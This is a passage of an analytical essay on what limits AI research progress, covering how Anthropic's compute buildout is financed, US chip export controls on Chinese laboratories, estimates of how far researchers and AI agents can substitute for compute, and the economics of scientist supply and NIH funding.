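All of this assumes that laboratories can raise the money. Their plans now cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* gives Anthropic's own optimistic forecast for 2025 as a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation.

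Outside investors lent nearly $50 billion for the buildout anyway. Epoch AI's case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) describes how the deals worked. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A group of lenders, led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, lends the money to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

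The lenders also have a claim on Broadcom, a chip company that profits when Google deploys more TPUs. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the lenders are still owed on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Broadcom doesn't have to supply that money at the start, but its guarantee is very valuable to a young company with a short credit history.

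The interest rates give an idea of how much Broadcom's guarantee saves the borrower. The first $6 billion of debt pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and the next $24 billion pays 5.75%. The last $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, has no guarantee from Broadcom, and is repaid only after the rest. On $24 billion, the difference between 5.75% and 8.5% comes to $660 million a year. The guarantee accounts for only part of that, because the lenders at 5.75% are also repaid before those at 8.5%.

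Five data centres account for the other $15.2 billion. Their developers borrow to build them and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, another TeraWulf site, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. It received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Lenders still asked for 7.75% interest there, probably because construction may run late and Google's promise has limits. Using several developers lets Anthropic have five sites built at once, which adds capacity sooner than building them one after another but does little to shorten the work at any one site.

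Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the next limit on frontier compute. The timing of the loans supports this, since lenders agreed to many of them in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualised revenue rose sharply to $47 billion in May. But they lent only $4.5 billion of the chip debt, about 13%, without a guarantee. The loans are therefore good evidence that lenders will fund a laboratory backed by a rich supplier, but much weaker evidence that they will fund one without that backing. The pace of hardware deliveries also limits the lending, because lenders release the chip money in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

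Suppliers can't guarantee debts without limit, either, because each new promise uses up some of the credit that makes the next one valuable. The US Federal Reserve looked closely at AI financing for the first time in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start at seven large technology companies, and more than $2 trillion of purchase commitments and guarantees. The seven include Broadcom and Google's parent. The Fed warned against comparing these sums directly with debt, because they are maximum amounts spread over many years.

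By the time the Fed published its figures, lenders had become much more nervous. In June, borrowing was still getting cheaper. The developer Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, for a data centre that the cloud company CoreWeave will use, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). New AI borrowing worldwide then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Big loans come irregularly, so one poor month proves little, but complaints soon followed. A data centre executive told the Financial Times that it was "much harder today" to finance one. In mid-October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders.

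According to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), the shortage also reached OpenAI, a frontier laboratory, which cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, the missing $10 billion would have paid for about ten weeks of compute. Around the same time, a large European bank was close to its limit on lending to the technology sector. Lenders had reason to hesitate, since the research firm Gartner estimated that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and expected AI to bring in no more than $3.6 trillion.

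Even the richest companies now need lenders. Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter to September, but the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Strong companies could still borrow heavily. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and another €15 billion between October 29 and November 5. On some of these bonds Microsoft pays 6.15%, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. AI isn't the only reason for such rates. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, notes that US government bond yields had risen sharply, which makes borrowing more expensive for everyone. The extra interest that companies pay on top of those yields had barely changed for safe companies and had risen slightly for risky ones.

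Higher interest rates alone probably don't slow the supply of compute much. If a company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in five equal yearly instalments, each instalment is $236 million at 5.75% interest and $254 million at 8.5%. That increase of about 8% is modest compared with a 30% rise in rents. Supply slows more when a lender refuses a loan or makes a developer wait six months for it.

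Weaker borrowers face most of the refusals and hard terms. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to make big concessions to its investors, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In late October, Bank of America analysts thought there was still ample capital for borrowers with good credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. According to prices Moltzen collected at the end of November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $2.3 million upfront and $500,000 a year. The same cover for Nvidia's debt cost $156,000 upfront and $100,000 a year.

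In early December 2026, strong borrowers can raise money at a higher price, but weak borrowers without a guarantor can raise little. The next test is TeraWulf's plan to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds within days for its Kentucky site. The company also plans to put in about $1 billion of its own. Google will guarantee Anthropic's rent there until Anthropic earns a good credit rating, even though Anthropic has just completed a record stock market listing.

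This matters to laboratories because they get much of their capacity from smaller cloud companies and developers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in the autumn that demand from such cloud companies was "off the charts" but that capital was scarce. Money can be what holds these companies back, and in that case a loan gets a data centre built sooner. Nvidia has an interest in such lending, and had already brought in the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing push. The effect on research is delayed. A loan that falls through this winter doesn't affect the chips in use today, but it may remove computing power that a laboratory expected to have in 2028.

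### Money without free access to chips

US export controls have limited which chips Chinese laboratories can buy. Since October 2022 the US government has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which kept Nvidia's A100 and H100 from Chinese buyers. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips, but the government restricted that too a year later. It has since tightened and loosened the limits several times. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, so Chinese investors can't simply pay to build an equivalent of TSMC. Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, has an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but in November 2026 Epoch AI was still writing about "China's compute gap".

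Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with money from a hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

DeepSeek put much of its effort into methods that need less compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The engineers also wrote software to keep the H800's slow links from holding up the calculation. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or just under two months, and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. The new methods did little to close the gap in compute, because DeepSeek published them and American laboratories could use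 them on far more chips.

A more direct way for Chinese laboratories to get round the ban was to rent chips abroad. For years US export controls mainly covered the sale of chips, not their use over the internet, so a laboratory could pay for time on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre.

Chinese companies also trained models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. A laboratory that does this needs fewer chips because its rival has already used the computing power needed to learn how to answer well. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. How much it helped is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called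 it one factor among several.

On November 19, 2026, a new US rule made renting much harder. Data centres now need licences for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't cover distillation, and its effect on renting will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how well it can identify the real customers behind cloud contracts. If enforcement works, Chinese laboratories will no longer be able to solve their shortage of computing power by spending more money.

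Chinese laboratories had less money as well as fewer chips, so comparing them with American ones doesn't isolate the effect of a chip shortage. OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 cost about 35 times what MiniMax spent in its comparable year. Liang's remark fits DeepSeek's modest plans, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have paid for compute on OpenAI's scale. The ban was also incomplete. Some companies had bought chips before it began, others rented or smuggled them, and the Chinese government at times discouraged purchases that the US government allowed.

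The results are just as hard to interpret. By Epoch AI's measure, models that anyone can download have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026, and the best of them are Chinese. That gap is small for laboratories with so much less compute, but it reflects how quickly they can learn from American work, through publications and distillation, as well as what they can discover with their own chips. If American laboratories had slowed down too, the Chinese ones would have had less to copy.

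Moonshot, another Chinese company, provides the most direct estimate of how much losing chips would slow a laboratory that has money. It expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026. This forecast comes from a company with a strong interest in having the rule removed.

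## Can more research labour, human or AI, make up for scarce computing power?

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still hire researchers or use AI agents. This extra labour saves some compute, but how much depends mostly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to keep running large ones.

### How labour saves compute

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for ten large experiments a month, and one idea in ten is good. If its researchers test ten ideas at full size, they find one good idea a month on average. They could instead come up with a hundred ideas and first give each a small trial that uses a hundredth as much compute. The hundred trials use as much compute as one large experiment, which leaves nine large experiments for the ideas that did best. If the small trials are perfectly reliable, the researchers confirm nine good ideas a month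 with the same compute, but they do about ten times as much thinking and programming. If the trial results are unrelated to how the ideas perform in large models, the researchers confirm an average of 0.9 good ideas a month, slightly fewer than they would have found without the trials.

Even when small trials are reliable, the large experiments limit how many ideas researchers can confirm. No number of researchers can confirm ten good ideas a month this way unless they trust the small trials enough to skip some of the large experiments.

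Researchers can also stop a failing run early, or rewrite the training code so that each run takes less time. AI models have become very good at rewriting such code, at least in tests. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. There is much less to gain when engineers have already tuned the code. In 2025, Google DeepMind used its AI agent AlphaEvolve to look for better algorithms, and the ones it found cut a language model's training time by 1%.

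Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* traced 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. By that count, a skilled team with few chips could have contributed a lot. But among the improvements that took substantial compute, the amount doubled every year. The list also leaves out the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed.

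### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for frontier AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory buys the cheapest mix that gets a given amount of research done. The substitution formula then gives

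ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where C is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 0, the laboratory keeps the same amount of compute per employee, because people and chips are useful only in fixed proportions. If σ is 1, it doubles the compute per employee, and if σ is 2.58, it provides six times as much. So σ is the slope of a line through the data.

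Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, give a σ of 2.58. At that value, people and compute are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up its research by adding people.

However, if an idea has to be tested on a model close in size to the laboratory's largest, the useful quantity is the number of these near-frontier experiments the laboratory can run, rather than its raw compute. That number is the laboratory's research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller models. Counting experiments this way, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the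 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same spending gives opposite answers because the price of an operation has fallen while the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen. Suppose an operation falls to a tenth of its price while the largest training run grows to use a hundred times as many operations. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much. If a laboratory also spends a growing share of its budget on compute, it is spending more on operations as they get cheaper, as it would if compute could replace people. But the same budget also shows it spending more on experiments even though they have become more expensive, as it would if people couldn't replace them.

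The estimate of −0.10 is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.18, but rises to 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for the guesswork in their data. A σ of 0.7 is then within two standard errors of the estimate, as are most of the values economists have found for capital and labour in other industries. The data are therefore consistent both with a laboratory where extra people help a fair amount and with one where they don't help at all.

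The estimates involve considerable guesswork. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. The best wage figures come from the accounts of DeepMind and of OpenAI in its nonprofit years, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, visa records and similar sources. Nobody had published research compute for each laboratory and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That ratio comes from The Information's report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

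The fixed ratio is most damaging to the estimate based on experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every laboratory could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2014 as in 2024. This assumption excludes the possibility that a laboratory responded to expensive experiments by running fewer of them, so only staff numbers and prices are left to determine σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

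Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 suggests a very different ratio: the company spent about nine times as much on the rest of research and development as on final training runs. Part of the difference from The Information's one third probably comes from labelling, since a company can book a large experiment as training. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the error would do no harm, because it would change only the constant in the equation. Differences between laboratories and years matter more. Denain and Wu's figures imply a ratio of about nine for OpenAI, seven for Z.ai and three and a half for MiniMax. If three companies differ that much within about a year, it is hard to believe that four companies kept the same ratio for a decade.

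Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out or recalculated:

| Data | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, which overstates how close the 0.89 figure is to the others. A σ just below 1 makes people and compute mild complements, so the finding that they are strong substitutes depends on how one calculates the price of a chip. The estimates based on experiments stay at or below zero, but they all use the fixed ratio.

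Whitfill and Wu point out a further problem with counting raw compute. If raw compute were the right measure, taking the size of the largest models into account shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. This is a reason to think that model size matters for research, though not a reason to trust the −0.10 estimate.

Both versions assume that laboratories pay market prices and can adjust freely. But laboratories pay much of their wages in shares, get some of their compute through deals with investors, and sometimes buy chips for research that they expect to use later for customers. With so few observations, any of these practices could change the estimate substantially. The study makes it much clearer what the disagreement is about, but the value of σ is still far from settled.

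### Do the experiments have to be large?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's study, thinks that researchers can do without most large experiments. If σ were 0.77, with equal weights, research could never go more than ten times as fast on today's chips, even with trillions of researchers far cleverer than any human. Davidson finds that ceiling implausible and doubts even a ceiling of 30. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as optimising every part of the training system and designing much better experiments at smaller scale. A washing-machine factory has few such options, so estimates of σ from manufacturing may make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1.

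This argument is only as reliable as people's intuitions about unlimited genius, which nobody has observed. A sceptic can accept the low ceiling, and Davidson grants that this is a respectable position.

The formula is easier to check against the past than against imaginary trillions of researchers. Suppose that researchers and compute contribute equally today, and that each researcher has a thousand times as much compute as in 2012. With σ = 1/2, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by only about 0.05%. That seems implausible, because in that year three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current boom. With σ = 5/6, the same doubling would have raised effort by 14%, which is at least believable.

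Someone who believes σ is low could reply that the formula doesn't hold over a thousandfold change, because researchers in 2012 used methods suited to the chips they had. That is probably true, but then they can't use the formula to predict a ceiling when AI multiplies labour a thousandfold. They could also reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models of the time. The largest models of 2012 were tiny too, so a researcher could run plenty of experiments near their size, and labour was useful then for the same reason as now.

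Davidson answers that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed down, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against a σ of zero for the world as a whole, but a weaker one for a single laboratory. The leading companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments at OpenAI may have held steady while the world's total fell. Research staff also grew enormously in those years, and some of them may have worked out how to extrapolate from small models. If so, labour did replace large experiments, but only after years of work on how to do it.

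Davidson adds that economists' estimates describe the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two AI forecasters, asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI researchers think a better researcher gets far more out of the same chips.

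Researchers can also reach the same goal by several routes. If large experiments become too expensive, a laboratory can work on data, or on the software that lets an existing model use tools and check its own work. Compute limits research as a whole only if it limits all of these routes. But a laboratory will try the best route first, so switching usually slows progress, even if it is faster than waiting for chips.

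Given these arguments, a σ near zero is unlikely and a σ of 2.58 is at most possible. Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 seems a reasonable guess for a laboratory with time to reorganise. Within that range, a hundred times as much labour with the same chips would raise research effort six- to tenfold.

### AI systems as research labour

AI agents may let a laboratory multiply its research labour by a hundred, which was impossible for most of the history of AI, but they also need chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run equals the compute it sets aside for them, times the efficiency of its methods, divided by the compute each one needs. A shortage of chips therefore limits AI labour too, and a chip that is running an agent isn't running an experiment. So far the agents are cheap. Those in Anthropic's April project cost about $22 per hour of work, much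 less than a human researcher. Better methods also let the same chips run more agents.

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the increase is more informative than the level.

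METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of how much a newer AI model speeds up research work. Participants each had eight working hours to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than people's own estimates of how much faster they work. But the trial covers only one task, with an obvious score, and it compares a new AI with an older one rather than with no AI. Making the script faster also saves compute, so labour was bound to be useful on this task.

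METR assessed research across the whole of Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but a doubling is only the best guess.

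METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the doubling in the pace of model improvement. If research compute didn't grow unusually fast either, AI labour must have made up for scarce compute on a large scale. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster better methods would have to arrive. If methods used to provide half of the improvement in models and growth in training compute the other half, methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to provide two thirds, they would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the doubling itself.

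Finding methods also takes experiments. If labour and research compute count equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise with the square of the speed-up, so by a factor of four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because a laboratory that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner. The size of the answer depends on σ:

| σ | Labour needed to double research effort | Labour needed to triple it |
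|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 5/6 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6 times |

In the table, research compute stays on its earlier trend and has the same weight as labour. If METR's estimate is right, either σ is well above 1/2 or Anthropic also increased its research compute faster than before.

Anthropic employees informally report that AI multiplies their labour about twelvefold, according to Cotra, which fits the middle rows. This is a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold speed-up would mean the company could give up AI and do equally well if its staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. People who use AI mostly for coding may feel twelve times as fast but fall far short of that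 standard. But outsiders have recently guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes.

Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic did increase its research compute, and that METR gave AI too much of the credit. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if AI makes researchers ten times as productive, the best response is to give them ten times the research compute. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. Tripling both inputs triples research effort, so on this account AI only has to multiply labour about threefold, which is much easier to believe than tenfold.

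Remarks by Anthropic's researchers support him. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Another said that people can try ten ideas at once and see which work. These researchers were using AI labour to run more experiments rather than to get by with fewer. So AI labour seems to have increased the demand for compute at a laboratory that can buy chips.

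Tadepalli's calculation is weakest in assuming that Anthropic could get more compute without paying more for each additional chip. If prices rose as it bought more, the company would have bought less, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. By Tadepalli's own arithmetic, METR's 80% is right if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which he considers too steep. But Anthropic probably paid a premium for compute at Colossus, which suggests that prices do rise for a buyer in a hurry, though one deal doesn't establish how steeply. A tenfold increase in research compute beyond the earlier trend would also have been physically difficult within a year. AI's share of the acceleration is therefore probably between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

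Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's contribution, because it only became worth buying once AI had made researchers faster. That would be a defensible way to assign credit, but it would mislead anyone who controls a budget, because AI would have sped up Anthropic's research by less if the company hadn't been able to pay for the extra chips.

METR also expected no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can buy more compute, not that it could manage well with what it has. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell which interpretation is right. Either way, the finding shouldn't reassure a laboratory that can't get more chips. Such a laboratory could run agents on some of the chips it already has, and with σ near 1, a tenfold increase in labour would roughly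 triple its research effort. A rival that could also add chips would get much more research from the same agents.

### How to find out

The cheapest way to learn more about σ is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with ten times the staff, ten times the compute, or both, although fewer managers have experience of such large changes than of doublings. Asking about doublings would reveal little about σ, because twice the staff has nearly the same effect whatever σ is. The answers would still be useful to funders. A manager who expects much more from doubling compute than from doubling staff has identified compute as the scarcer input, and a funder could act on that at once.

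Managers may also be wrong, so Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A company could randomly assign teams to receive extra staff, extra compute, both or neither. With the two inputs weighted equally, quadrupling staff alone would raise research effort by 60% if σ is 1/2 and by 125% if σ is 2, while quadrupling both would raise it fourfold in either case. The comparison doesn't depend on wages, chip prices or an assumed ratio of research to training compute, which are the weak points of the existing estimate.

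Such a trial would be hard to run well. Teams at one company share discoveries, so a team given extra chips would also help the teams it is compared with. Research has no agreed measure of success, and good ideas come too irregularly for a trial of a few dozen teams to give a clear answer within months. A short trial would also miss what people learn to do once they have reorganised around plentiful labour, which Davidson expects to matter most. The company would also have to take scarce chips away from work that its managers consider more urgent.

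METR's fixed task offers a smaller version that avoids some of these problems. Every participant works alone towards the same score, so nobody has to judge the value of an idea, and the trial takes days rather than months. METR varied only the AI model. If it also gave some participants ten times the compute for their test runs, it could directly measure how far a better AI makes up for less compute, at least on small, well-defined tasks such as speeding up a script.

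## Does more money buy more research, or only higher pay for the same researchers?

Training a scientist takes even longer than building a chip factory. In the United States, a doctorate in science or engineering takes four to eight years on top of a four-year degree, so a student drawn in by this year's salaries may not start research for a decade. Until then, employers with new money compete for existing scientists.

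### What a bigger budget does to pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains the problem with a very short equation:

E = N × w

If the number of scientists and engineers can't rise, any increase in research spending goes entirely into higher wages, just as extra money for a fixed stock of chips only raises their price. Romer also calculated how many more research workers a large increase would require. At the time, raising American research spending by 1% of national income meant about $100 billion a year. Hiring and equipping a research worker cost about $200,000, so the country would have needed 500,000 more of them.

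The clearest evidence that higher pay absorbs part of the money comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), which compared scientists' wages in a large government survey with changes in federal research spending. During the defence build-up from 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to national income. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, which makes it less likely that a general boom in engineering explains the result.

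Goolsbee calculated that earlier estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because they counted pay rises as research. If so, the real benefit is about two-thirds to three-quarters of what was estimated. The extra pay also affects firms that get no government money. A computer manufacturer has to match what defence contractors pay electrical engineers, so its own research becomes more expensive and it does less.

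These wage effects were measured over a few years. Over a longer period, higher pay should attract more students, but Romer doubted that American universities would let more of them graduate in science and engineering. About 21% of white students started university intending to take a degree in natural science or engineering, but only 13% finished with one. Attrition was higher among minority students. Grading was also harsher in science courses. At 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Students also knew little about what they would earn. When Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments of science and engineering for information, none told him what its graduates were paid, while seven of ten business schools did.

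The supply of scientists did respond over a decade, mainly because the United States let foreign students in. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Non-citizens earned about 4,500 of the extra doctorates and citizens about 2,000.

Romer proposed funding the supply of scientists and engineers as well as the demand for them, for instance through grants to universities that raise the share of their degrees awarded in science and engineering, and new fellowships for graduate students. The best precedent is computer science, which the US government helped to create as an academic discipline in the 1960s. Forty years later, Romer wrote that people's appreciation of its benefits was still growing.

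Newer data also suggest that researchers respond weakly to money. *Defensive Hiring* links American patents from 1970 to 2019 to the stock-market value of the firms that own them. When the average value of patents in a field rises by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rises by only 0.14%. The response has weakened, from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% since. If the number of researchers responded this weakly to their pay, a field that doubled its spending on them would get 9% more researchers and pay each 84% more, based on the average response. Based on the recent response, it would get 5% more and pay each 91% more. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because inventors usually receive only part of what their patents are worth. A 1% rise in their pay might therefore attract more people than a 1% rise in patent value does.

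### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003 the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, from just under $14 billion a year to about $27 billion. Academic medical centres expanded and hired many young researchers, often on salaries that lasted only as long as the grants. Congress then kept the budget nearly flat.

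In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen saw no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research from the doubling. They found that it had made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

Because grants last for several years, new awards can fall when a fast-growing budget stops growing, even if it isn't cut. Suppose an agency starts 100 five-year grants a year, so that it supports 500 at any time. If its budget grows by 15% a year for five years, about the NIH's pace, it can start 175 grants in the first year of growth and 231 in the fifth. If the budget then stays level, the agency can start only 175 in the sixth year, about a quarter fewer than the year before, because only the 175 grants from the first year of growth have ended.

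At the NIH, this happened just as researchers hired during the boom began applying for their own grants. The share of applications that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. When students attracted by a boom finish their training in a slump, later students see this and stay away, and the field may be short of people again a few years later. Engineering has gone through this cycle several times.

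The new money brought in many junior researchers rather than simply raising the pay of the same scientists, but their opportunities to later get a laboratory and a stable job of their own did not keep up. It is harder to judge whether the doubling was worth the money. Nobody knows what American medicine would have discovered without it, and Freeman and Van Reenen were writing only five years after it ended, while research may take much longer than that to reach patients.

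### Grants near the funding line

Individual grants have an obvious comparison group, unlike a national budget. Scientists with grants publish more than scientists without them, partly because reviewers try to pick the best applicants. To separate the effect of the money from the effect of ability, economists compare applicants who scored just above the funding line with those just below it, because the two groups are about equally good but only the first got grants.

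*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase on the roughly fourteen papers the recipient would have published without it.

Jacob and Lefgren have a better explanation for this than wasted money, which is that scientists who lose an NIH grant look for funding elsewhere, and good ones often find it. The study therefore compares scientists who have NIH money with scientists who, in many cases, have money from another source. For applicants with other options, NIH money wasn't what limited their research. If the NIH rejected everyone at once, the applicants would all turn to the same few foundations, and research would suffer far more than the 7% suggests.

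Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided part of this problem by studying whole areas of research instead of individual scientists. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, mostly organised by disease or part of the body, and about 180 review committees, each covering a scientific topic. A committee ranks applications to several institutes, and each institute then funds the ones it receives in order of rank until its budget runs out. Of ten borderline applications on cell signalling in cancer, six may be funded in one year and four in another, by luck. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to measure what happens when an area gets more money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

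They found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The count includes private patents in the area that don't cite any NIH-funded work, so if companies had cut their own research there because the government was doing it for them, this would have lowered the total. Money therefore does seem to have been short at the level of a research area. The borderline projects were useful, and other funders hadn't fully made up for the missing grants. But patents differ enormously in value, so a funder can't judge from the number alone whether they were worth $10 million.

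### Firms that can't get money elsewhere

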